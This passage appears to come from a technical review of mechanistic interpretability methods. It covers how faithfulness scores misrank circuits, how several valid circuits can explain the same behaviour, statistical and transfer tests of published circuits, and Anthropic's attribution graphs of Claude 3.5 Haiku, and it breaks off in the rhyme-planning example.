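For example, suppose circuits A and B each have 100 edges and both match the model exactly on nine prompts out of ten. On the tenth, the model gives "Mary" 55% and "John" 45%. Circuit A gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, while circuit B gives "Mary" 48% and "John" 52%. Circuit A agrees with the model on all ten answers, so its Q is 100%. Circuit B agrees on nine, so its Q is 90%. But B's probabilities on the tenth prompt are much closer to the model's, so B has the higher F, averaging about −0.001 over the ten prompts compared with −0.041 for A. If A is the better circuit because its Q is higher, F ranks the two in the wrong order, and choosing by F lowers agreement with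 the model by 10 percentage points.

### Random edits to reference circuits

The researchers first tested the score without using a search method. They took a reference circuit, removed some of its components at random and added an equal number from outside it. The edits ranged from one component to 75% of the circuit. They did this for four published circuits in pretrained models and for ten circuits from InterpBench. The table shows how often F misranked two edited versions of the same published circuit, with the average loss of Q in percentage points in brackets:

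| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name task | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On Greater-Than, a zero-ablation score is no better at predicting which circuit has the higher Q than a coin toss, which would misrank about half the pairs. When the researchers replaced half the edges of the published Greater-Than circuit, the resulting circuits had an average Q of 56%, compared with 99.7% for the original. Even so, zero ablation misranked the original against 26 of these 30 circuits.

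The circuits and their Q values are the same in all three columns, so the differences must come from the ablation used for F. Mean ablation misranked more pairs than zero ablation on the name task, so zero ablation is not always the worst choice. Resampling did best on all four tasks, but Q also uses resampling, which gives it an advantage in this comparison.

### Circuits from four search methods

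The researchers then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, the edge-level form of subnetwork probing. They ran each method 30 times per task and extracted circuits of the same size as the reference. Each comparison involved two different circuits that the same method had found for the same task. On the four tasks in pretrained models, the results were:

| Method | Misranked, resampling | Average loss of Q | Misranked, zero ablation | Average loss of Q |
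|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

Under resampling, these rates are higher than those for the random edits, probably because circuits from the same method are more alike. The edited circuits include badly damaged ones that are easy to identify with almost any score. EAP-IG's circuits for Greater-Than have an average Q of 99.7%, so they differ little. On the InterpBench models, resampling misranked between 2.5% and 16.2% of pairs, and the average loss was at most 0.34 points for any method.

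Changing the formula for F did not help. Under resampling, the KL divergence misranked 18.0% of all the pairs from pretrained models, the logit difference 16.4% and the probability difference 17.6%.

### Context distortion and the restoration experiment

The paper attributes the misrankings partly to what it calls context distortion. The heads in a circuit also receive signals from components outside it. When an experimenter replaces those signals, the heads compute on combinations of inputs that may never occur in the intact model. A circuit can then score well because the replacements happen not to disrupt its heads. Nainani and colleagues had found a related effect in the name circuit, which outperformed the full model on some sentences because the ablation had removed information about the second "Mary".

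To test this explanation, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs from the search results. In every pair, the loss of Q was at least 0.5 points and F preferred the wrong circuit on both the validation and the test prompts. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Choose some of the connections that the circuits exclude, and give them the values they have in the intact model on the same prompt. Keep all the other replacements.
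2. Calculate F again for both circuits on the validation prompts.
3. If the circuit with the higher original Q now has the higher F, check whether the same restoration also works on the test prompts.

They grouped the connections by the component that receives them and tried ten random selections at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, a selection of the smallest size was enough to do this, typically by restoring 17 connections into a single component.

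### Testing the argument

Q comes from runs in which the signals outside the circuit belong to other prompts. A higher Q therefore shows only that a circuit does better under resampling, not that it works better in an undisturbed model. When F also uses resampling, F and Q differ only in their prompts and in whether they compare probabilities or answers. Because both measures share the altered context, it can contribute to those misrankings only by affecting probabilities and answers differently.

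A measure based on probabilities and one based on answers can also favor different circuits without either being wrong. In the example with ten prompts, circuit A gives the model's answer more often, while circuit B is closer to the model's probabilities. Which is better depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the model's choice or its confidence. The paper acknowledges that the two measures can disagree, and asks whether the losses are large enough to matter.

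Under resampling, the losses from misranking are mostly small. The median loss among misranked pairs from the search methods was 0.67 points in pretrained models. With 100 test prompts and three replacements for each, one answer changes Q by a third of a point on tasks with one answer per prompt. A typical misranking therefore reflects a difference of about two answers out of 300, and another sample of prompts could well reverse it. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs involved a loss of five points or more.

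The large losses under zero ablation can also be interpreted another way. If the ablation partly defines the task, as Miller and colleagues argue, then F under zero ablation and Q under resampling test different tasks. The Greater-Than circuit was found by patching in values from similar sentences, and it may depend on information those sentences share. Zero ablation removes that information, just as it removes the constant contributions from outside the circuit in InterpBench's models. The rankings may disagree because the circuits were never meant to work without these contributions.

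The restoration experiment's 96 successes out of 100 are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers selected the cases and allowed up to 50 attempts at each. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of reversing a ranking on both sets of prompts, at least one attempt would succeed in 99.5% of cases. They ran no matched random controls. A useful control would be to restore signals in pairs that F already ranks correctly. If those rankings reversed just as often, restoration might only be reshuffling close scores. The researchers also kept the circuits' original ranking by Q without measuring Q again after restoring the signals, so the circuit that was better under resampling might not be better in the restored context.

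The reversals usually held on the test prompts as well. At the 40% level, the researchers found a successful restoration on the validation prompts in 88 cases, and in 87 of these at least one such restoration also worked on the test prompts. At the 5% level, this was true of 60 out of 72 cases. The order of two faithfulness scores can thus depend on a few connections that neither explanation mentions, but it is unclear whether those connections caused the original misranking.

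The choice of ablation affects the ranking of circuits as well as their individual scores, so a circuit that scores best under zero ablation may do much worse under resampling. Under resampling, F ordered most of the edited circuits correctly and is useful for rejecting bad ones, but a small difference in F is not a good reason to choose between two good circuits. These results do not establish the broader claim that faithfulness steers researchers towards the wrong mechanism. The paper acknowledges that its evidence concerns how well circuits reproduce behaviour, not which of them recovers the mechanism.

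### Using faithfulness as a reward

A misleading score can do more harm when a method also uses it to guide the search. The reward for the reinforcement-learning agent in *MechRL* depends partly on faithfulness. The agent starts with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest and removes them in batches or by component until it decides to stop. After each removal, it receives a new faithfulness score,

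f = 1 − (KL divergence of the circuit / KL divergence with every edge cut)

All edges outside the circuit carry values from a corrupted prompt. The reward is the change in

w × (share of the 3,000 edges removed) − λ × (shortfall of f below a target)

The target is slightly below the score of the full set of 3,000 edges. Suppose w is 1, λ is 10 and the target is 0.90. Removing 30 edges adds 0.01 to the first term. If f stays above 0.90, the agent gains 0.01. If f falls from 0.91 to 0.89, the shortfall subtracts 0.10, for a net loss of 0.09. The agent therefore has no incentive to raise f above the target, and it gains by removing any edge that does not affect f. After training, the method runs the agent several times on a behaviour and keeps the circuit with the highest f, so it uses f for both training and final selection.

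The paper notes that the agent might exploit its reward and reports three checks on the circuits. Two of them bring f close to zero, one by removing the circuit from the full model and the other by replacing the circuit with a random one of the same size. But both use the same score as the reward, and a random circuit is a weak baseline. A circuit that differs from the agent's in 5% or 20% of its edges, as in the random-edit experiment, would be a harder test.

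The third check, which compares the circuit's components with those named in earlier studies, is more independent. For each of six new behaviours with published components, the agent recovered all of them or all but one. But its circuit for choosing a gendered pronoun has 628 edges, which could involve a large share of the model's heads. Finding all seven published components in that circuit is good evidence only if random circuits of the same size usually miss some. After brief extra training, the agent needed 390 edges for this behaviour, while ACDC reached an f of 0.94 with 67. ACDC found the smaller circuit for nine of the ten behaviours compared, although it usually needed more runs of the model.

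These results don't show that MechRL's circuits are wrong. MechRL's score uses values from corrupted prompts, so the modest losses under resampling are more relevant to it than the large losses under zero ablation. Edge-SP, which also trains directly on faithfulness, had the lowest misranking rate of the four methods on pretrained models, but its circuits for completing acronyms reproduced only 33% of the model's answers, while each of the other methods reached at least 83%. Both its objective and its limited training may have contributed to the low agreement. Measuring answer agreement on new prompts, with an ablation not used in training, is a sensible check for any method that trains on a faithfulness score.

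### Reporting several scores

The toolkit CircuitKIT reports six diagnostics for each circuit instead of a single faithfulness score. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, justify this by pointing out that how a circuit is judged depends on the ablation. They credit Miller and colleagues with showing that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. The paper by Miller and colleagues shows large changes in the scores of individual circuits, but does not report such a reversal. The random-edit experiment is more direct evidence that rankings can change, although it ranks circuits and not methods.

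Several scores are more informative than one only if they are not all wrong in the same cases. Among discovered circuits in pretrained models, the circuit with the lower Q scored better on KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons across the three ablations. In 144 of these, its Q was at least five points lower. The three scores come from the same ablated runs, so anything that distorts the runs can affect them all. Comparing scores from different ablations would better test whether a result depends on the method, provided the researcher says which task each ablation defines.

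Seth and colleagues also connect discovered circuits to tools for pruning, editing and fine-tuning the model, and use standard benchmarks to measure how the modified model performs. This tests whether a circuit is useful for changing the model and does not require isolating the circuit by ablation. Researchers need to decide in advance which diagnostic fits their question. Otherwise, when the diagnostics disagree, they can report whichever one favours their circuit.

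## Different circuits for the same behaviour

Even when researchers agree on a score and an ablation, several circuits may pass equally well. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, where an explanation is identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same criteria. They tested whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit.

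### Every circuit for XOR

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to compute it from simpler logic gates, for example:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute XOR. They then ran every subgraph with all other neurons and connections removed, and 85 of the subgraphs gave the right answer every time.

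Next they looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. A reading divides each neuron's activations into a range that counts as 0 and a range that counts as 1. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if the dividing line is at 0.3 and AND if it is at 0.7. Either reading is allowed if the gates assigned to later neurons fit with it. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

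The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a formula and looking for neurons that behave like its steps. To test a match, they changed the value of a step in the formula, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. For the two formulas above, they found 159 placements in the network that passed this test perfectly, with several for each formula.

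Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

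These counts probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. The neuron in the example roughly adds its inputs, and both AND and OR are crude descriptions of that sum, so some of the conflict comes from allowing each neuron only two values. The circuit test also checks only whether a subgraph can do the task alone. A test that also measured the effect of the excluded parts might reject some of the 85 circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria like this, which would require an explanation to account for the whole network and include a reason for leaving anything out. They found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

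Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation only needs to help people predict or control the network. They draw a comparison with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying entities but predict the same results. The XOR experiment partly supports this view. Changing the network at any of the 159 placements has the effect the formula predicts, so someone who only wants to control the output can use any of them. But these tests can't show that the network computes XOR by the first formula, because the second formula passes them too. There may still be a single best explanation, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe, but finding it would require other evidence.

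### A minimal circuit with a smaller one inside

Wang and colleagues' criteria are stricter than a test of whether a circuit works alone, because they also compare the circuit with the model after removing components from both. In a post for the winter 2023–24 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, Niels and Iván show that these criteria can still accept two circuits when one contains the other.

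In their example, node A does the task perfectly by itself. A second node always outputs −1 and a third always outputs +1. The model adds all three outputs. Removing a node sets its output to zero.

| Circuit | Score |
|---|---|
| A, −1 and +1 (the full model) | 1 |
| A and −1 | 0 |
| A and +1 | 0 |
| A alone | 1 |

The three-node circuit is faithful and complete because it is the whole model. It also counts as minimal, because removing any one node ruins the score. Yet A alone is also faithful, complete and minimal. The minimality test removes only one node at a time, so it does not detect that the other two can be removed together.

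Merging −1 and +1 gives a single node that always outputs zero. Removing this node does nothing, so the full circuit is no longer minimal. Whether a circuit is minimal can therefore depend on how finely the researcher divides the model. Oddly, the circuit of A and +1 also fails the completeness test, but passes it when +1 is removed.

As with the constant contributions in InterpBench's models, this problem arises only under zero ablation. But two nodes whose outputs vary and always cancel would cause the same problem under mean ablation. Replacing one of them with its average stops them from cancelling, while replacing both does not. Testing every group of nodes would solve the problem but is as impractical as a full test of completeness.

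### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three requirements for an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

- Equivalence (does the circuit preserve the behaviour?): the circuit and the model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts. A circuit fails if its share of wins is clearly outside the range from 40% to 60%.
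- Independence (is the behaviour located in the circuit?): once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relationship with the full model's scores.
- Minimality (does the circuit have unnecessary edges?): removing an edge should change the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To obtain irrelevant edges, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit. A circuit fails if one of its own edges clearly matters more than these added edges in less than 90% of comparisons.

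They applied the tests to six circuits, two of them compiled by Tracr:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, fraction program | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, list-reversing program | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name task | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

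The two circuits from GPT-2 small failed every test, while the induction and documentation circuits come from much smaller models. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% of those in the name circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

Failing the equivalence test can mean very little, because the test ignores the size of the difference between the model's and the circuit's scores. If the model scores 3.00 on every prompt and the circuit scores 2.99, the circuit fails because the model always scores higher. A circuit that scores 0 on half of the prompts and 6 on the other half passes, because it outscores the model half the time. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence, since it only means that the test did not detect a violation. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss violations.

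More lenient tests compared the circuits with random ones. The name and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. These circuits clearly contain important connections, even though they fall short of the ideal.

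However, damage alone is not a reliable measure of quality. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts, doing so only in the name circuit or the Greater-Than circuit caused more damage than doing so throughout the model.

### Recurring parts and specific parts

A circuit found for a different task is a harder baseline to beat than a random set of edges, because it also contains parts the model needs. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used this comparison to measure specificity, which is how much more removing a circuit harms its own task than other tasks. They also measured consistency, which is how much the same parts recur across examples of one task.

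Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice task about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They studied five models with two to four billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every component with EAP-IG and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit then consisted of all components that appeared in at least half of these individual circuits. They defined reuse as

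reuse = average over examples of (components shared with the task's circuit / components in the example's circuit)

If an example's circuit has 20 components and 18 of them are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 90%.

For specificity, they set a circuit's outputs to zero and measured the loss of accuracy on 200 new examples:

specificity gap = loss on a task from removing its own circuit − average loss on that task from removing each other task's circuit

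For example, if removing the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 55 points on average, the gap is 5 points.

They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with single MLP neurons. They also repeated everything with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces EAP-IG's gradients with a signal that preserves the total attribution from layer to layer.

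| Units | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but barely specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. In one of the Llama models, the circuits for all six tasks share 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One of those heads attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests that it has a general role.

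The make-up of the circuits may explain much of this result. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks. The top 10% is about 23 components, and over 90% of the components in the Gemma circuits are MLP blocks, so these circuits contain most of the model's MLP blocks. Removing so many would probably ruin performance on almost any task, so a gap near zero is poor evidence that the tasks share an algorithm.

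Li and Subramani partly addressed this by removing only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. This usually reduced performance on the other tasks about as much as on the task itself. Addition was the exception. Removing the components exclusive to its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

Neuron circuits show the reverse pattern. Only a small share of each example's neurons recurs across examples, on the order of a thousand in models with more than 200,000, but those neurons matter much more to their own task than to others. The name task is an exception, since removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani also tried sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, so none of the three kinds of unit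 produced circuits that were both consistent and specific.

The choice of method also changed Li and Subramani's circuits considerably. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for addition had an overlap (shared components as a fraction of all those in either circuit) of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for addition and science questions had an overlap of 0.56. If circuits are compared only by their components, two different tasks can therefore look more alike than two analyses of the same task.

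This disagreement may only mean that one method chose worse parts, so it does not show that the model has two mechanisms for one task. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC on a copying task. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the two methods' circuits had an overlap of 0.28. At equal size, ACDC's circuits gave the right answer 88% of the time and EAP-IG's only 2%. Different circuits are evidence of alternative explanations only if both reproduce the behaviour well.

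### Noise, redundancy or separate mechanisms

Circuits also differ when the method stays the same and only the prompts change. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute such differences mostly to the search for circuits, while Rai and colleagues take a circuit's failure to transfer between prompt variants as evidence that the model uses several mechanisms.

In the copying task, the model sees five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words and then the first five again, and it must predict the target. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the words were in the model's training text, using four frequency bands and a control condition that mixed them. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC on three separate sets of prompts in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

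Circuits had different edges even within the same word-frequency band. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. This difference was small but reliably above zero in all five models, so word frequency influences which edges ACDC keeps.

To test whether those edges have different functions, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the ones found in only one condition. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition where ACDC had found the extra edges, and by 73.3 points on the others. The second gain is 97% of the first, compared with 81% in the smallest model and 93% to 96% in the rest. Edges that looked specific to rare words were thus almost as useful for common ones.

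A core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions did nearly as well as a full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. When the researchers swapped internal vectors between prompts, the output in the same four models followed the swapped-in vector at least 94% of the time, whether the prompts came from the same band or different bands.

A test that finds no separate mechanisms is informative only if it can detect them when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model must either copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLP blocks did the opposite. When the researchers ran the same procedure on these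 six models, the circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

The control used two very different mechanisms, so the procedure might still miss subtler differences. The transfer test could also miss an advantage smaller than about one to three percentage points. Another limitation is that the circuits merge token positions. Repeating the experiment with subject-verb agreement supported the main result, although one of the five models showed a small but significant advantage of 1.9 points on the band where ACDC had found the circuit.

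Rai and colleagues made larger changes to the prompts. Their 32 variants covered the name task, addition, completing a repeated sequence and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks for the contents of one box. Across three models, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither direction for 7.

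Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

Rai and colleagues also examined circuits discovered from mixtures of two tasks. With equal parts addition and entity binding, the Llama model's circuit recovered 92% of performance on addition and 70% on binding. The circuit found on addition alone scored −17% on binding, and the binding circuit scored 12% on addition. The mixed circuit's high score came from combining the two separate circuits. Of its edges, 28% appeared in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit and 2% in neither.

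The findings conflict less than the conclusions do. Completing a repeated sequence is essentially the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied. All nine pairs of its variants transferred in both directions. Most of the failures involved the name task or entity binding, where the variants changed the problem's structure and not just how common the words were.

The two papers also set different standards for transfer. Rai and colleagues count any loss of the logit difference beyond sampling noise as a failure. Bayat Makou and colleagues count correct answers, which may stay the same when the logit difference shrinks. By the stricter standard, some of the copying circuits might also fail in one direction. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words answered 92.1% of the prompts with common words correctly, but circuits for common words answered only 71.7% of the prompts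 with rarer words correctly. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, because the circuits for rarer words have more edges. Differences in size cannot explain the failures that Rai and colleagues report, since all of their circuits contain 5% of the model's edges. But a harder variant may still need some edges that an easier one does not.

Rai and colleagues estimated sampling noise by resampling the test prompts, but did not include the variation between repeated searches. A stronger test would be to find several circuits for each variant and check whether they transfer worse between variants than between repeated searches on the same variant.

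Overlap alone can't distinguish these cases:

| Circuits compared | Overlap of edges | Does the circuit or its specific edges transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, same frequency band, largest Pythia | 0.385 | Yes |
| Copying, different bands, largest Pythia | 0.366 | Mostly |
| Entity binding, first and eighth object, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.41 | Poorly from first to eighth |
| Copying rule and memorised table | 0.21 | No |

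The entity-binding circuits share more edges than the copying circuits do, but transfer worse. Across all the pairs Rai and colleagues tested, the median overlap was 0.54 for those that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for those that transferred in only one.

Repeating the search can show how much of the difference between circuits is noise. In the largest Pythia model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the other sets of prompts. Many of the edges are therefore interchangeable or unnecessary.

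The alternative circuits look more like variations around a shared core than separate, complete copies of the mechanism. If the model contained several complete copies, removing one would leave another to do the task. But when Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced a circuit's edges with corrupted values, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the others.

A researcher whose circuits differ can make stronger claims as the evidence accumulates:

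| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Repeated searches return different edges, but the circuits work equally well | No single run identifies the necessary edges |
| Circuits for two kinds of prompt differ but work on both | There is no good evidence of separate mechanisms |
| Transfer between kinds of prompt is clearly worse than between repeats | The circuit is limited to one kind of prompt, and the mechanism may differ |
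| In addition, removing different parts of the full model damages each kind of prompt separately | The model relies on different mechanisms |

The third row has another possible explanation. A circuit may have the right heads but lack an input that the new prompts require, as happened with repeated names in GPT-2.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts with similar edge scores and then finding a circuit for each group, to avoid merging several mechanisms into one circuit. They rightly treat the groups as hypotheses, since similar scores do not establish that two prompts share a mechanism.

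### Carrying a finding to another model

Moving to another model raises the question of what would count as the same circuit. As Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. If someone trains the same architecture again from different random weights, there is no reason to expect head 9 to do the same job. Trott suggests five ways in which two models' components might correspond:

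- Function: they do the same job.
- Position: they are at a similar depth.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relations: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configuration: they occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights.

A claim may carry over in one of these respects and not in another. Trott tested position and development with heads that attend to the preceding token. The study covered four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from nine different random starting points. For every head at 16 stages of training, Trott measured

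average attention to the preceding token = sum of the attention each token after the first gives to the token before it / number of those tokens

In all four sizes, a strong head of this kind emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens of text. It emerged earlier in larger models and reached a higher peak. The depth of these heads varied more than their timing, especially between sizes. Finding such a head in one Pythia model therefore helps predict fairly well when another will develop one, but is less useful for predicting its depth.

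This was a favourable case because the models share their training data and have similar architectures, and attending to the preceding token is useful for almost any text. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, which does not establish what they do.

In the copying study, heads with the attention pattern of an induction head were concentrated among the components common to all five conditions in every Pythia model above 70 million parameters. These heads were also more strongly connected through their weights to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers were. This is some evidence that the two-part induction circuit recurs across model sizes, even though many of the edges that ACDC returns do not.

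Bayat Makou and colleagues cite similar results from Tigges and colleagues (2024), who followed the name task through training and across Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithm stayed stable while the individual components changed. Researchers can therefore reasonably hypothesize that the roles found in one model also exist in a related one, but they have to locate the heads again and test what they do.

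## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most of the circuits described so far consist of attention heads and MLP blocks that matter across a set of prompts. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published two companion papers that trace how a model produces a single answer, using much smaller units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and evaluates it mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

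### From a prompt to a graph

The units are features from a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP block. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

imitated output of MLP block n = sum over all features in layers 1 to n of (activation × output vector for block n)

Training makes these sums match the real MLP outputs while keeping most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

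Letting one feature write to many layers shortens the graphs, because models often amplify the same signal in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of length seven of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in layer 1. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the merged graph hides. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph is easier to read but misdescribes the computation.

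Ameisen and colleagues build the graph for a prompt in six steps:

1. Replace every MLP block with the transcoder's imitation. The result is the replacement model.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, record how much each attention head attends to each position, and fix these attention patterns. Also fix the factors by which the model rescales its vectors.
3. At every layer and position, measure the gap between the real MLP output and the imitation, and add it back as a constant. These constants are the error nodes.
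4. Calculate how much each token, active feature and error node contributes to each later feature and to the output.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
6. Label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

After step 3, the substitute's output exactly matches the original model's on this prompt, however poor the transcoder is, because the error nodes make up any difference. The match is therefore not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

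Step 2 makes step 4 simple, because only linear operations remain between one feature and the next. As in Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoder circuits, the weight of an edge is the source feature's activation times the strength of its connection to the target. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its total input. For example, a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 2 and a connection strength of 0.5 contributes 1.0 to a "Texas" feature. If another feature contributes 0.3 and an error node contributes −0.2, the total input is 1.1. The "Texas" feature activates if this total exceeds its threshold.

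Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To choose which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and turn the weights into each node into shares that add up to 1. They then multiply the shares along every path and add up the paths. If the matrix A holds the shares, the influence of every node on every other is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the output gets 50% of its input from one feature, which gets 40% of its input from another. This path gives the second feature an influence of 20% on the output. The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence and typically removes nine out of ten nodes.

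Step 6 depends on judgement. In one example, the model has to form an acronym from "National Digital Analytics Group", and three features respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts. All three lead to the same later features, because only the word's initial D matters here. The researchers therefore merge them into one "supernode". They also tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

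### How closely the substitute matches the model

Without fixed attention or error nodes, the replacement model for the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones. The figure may be lower for Haiku, whose transcoder has a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model's.

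Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. Two scores measure how much this matters. In a graph for a sentence that continues with "telephone", also from the 18-layer model, the completeness score was 0.80, so error nodes supplied about a fifth of the input to the nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score was 0.61, which means that 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt and the other 39% began in error nodes.

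The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because the unexplained part compounds from step to step. If each of two steps accounts for 80% of its input, together they account for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. With separate transcoders for each layer, the same prompt scored 0.78 for completeness and 0.37 for replacement.

A close fit also doesn't guarantee that the substitute responds to changes as the original does. Over 20 prompts, the graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The two models diverged considerably over further layers.

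Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a set of hypotheses and test them on the original model. They usually multiply a group of features by a negative number and measure what changes. Some of these tests are almost certain to succeed, because the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the same fixed weights that produced the edge between them. For this reason, they rely most on changes in the model's output.

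### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, writing the line word by word and combining rhyme and meaning only at the end to choose "rabbit".

The graph for "rabbit" contradicted this. Important features were already active at the line break before the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" led to features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and these led to features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit". The new hypothesis was that the model selects possible last words in advance and writes towards one of them.

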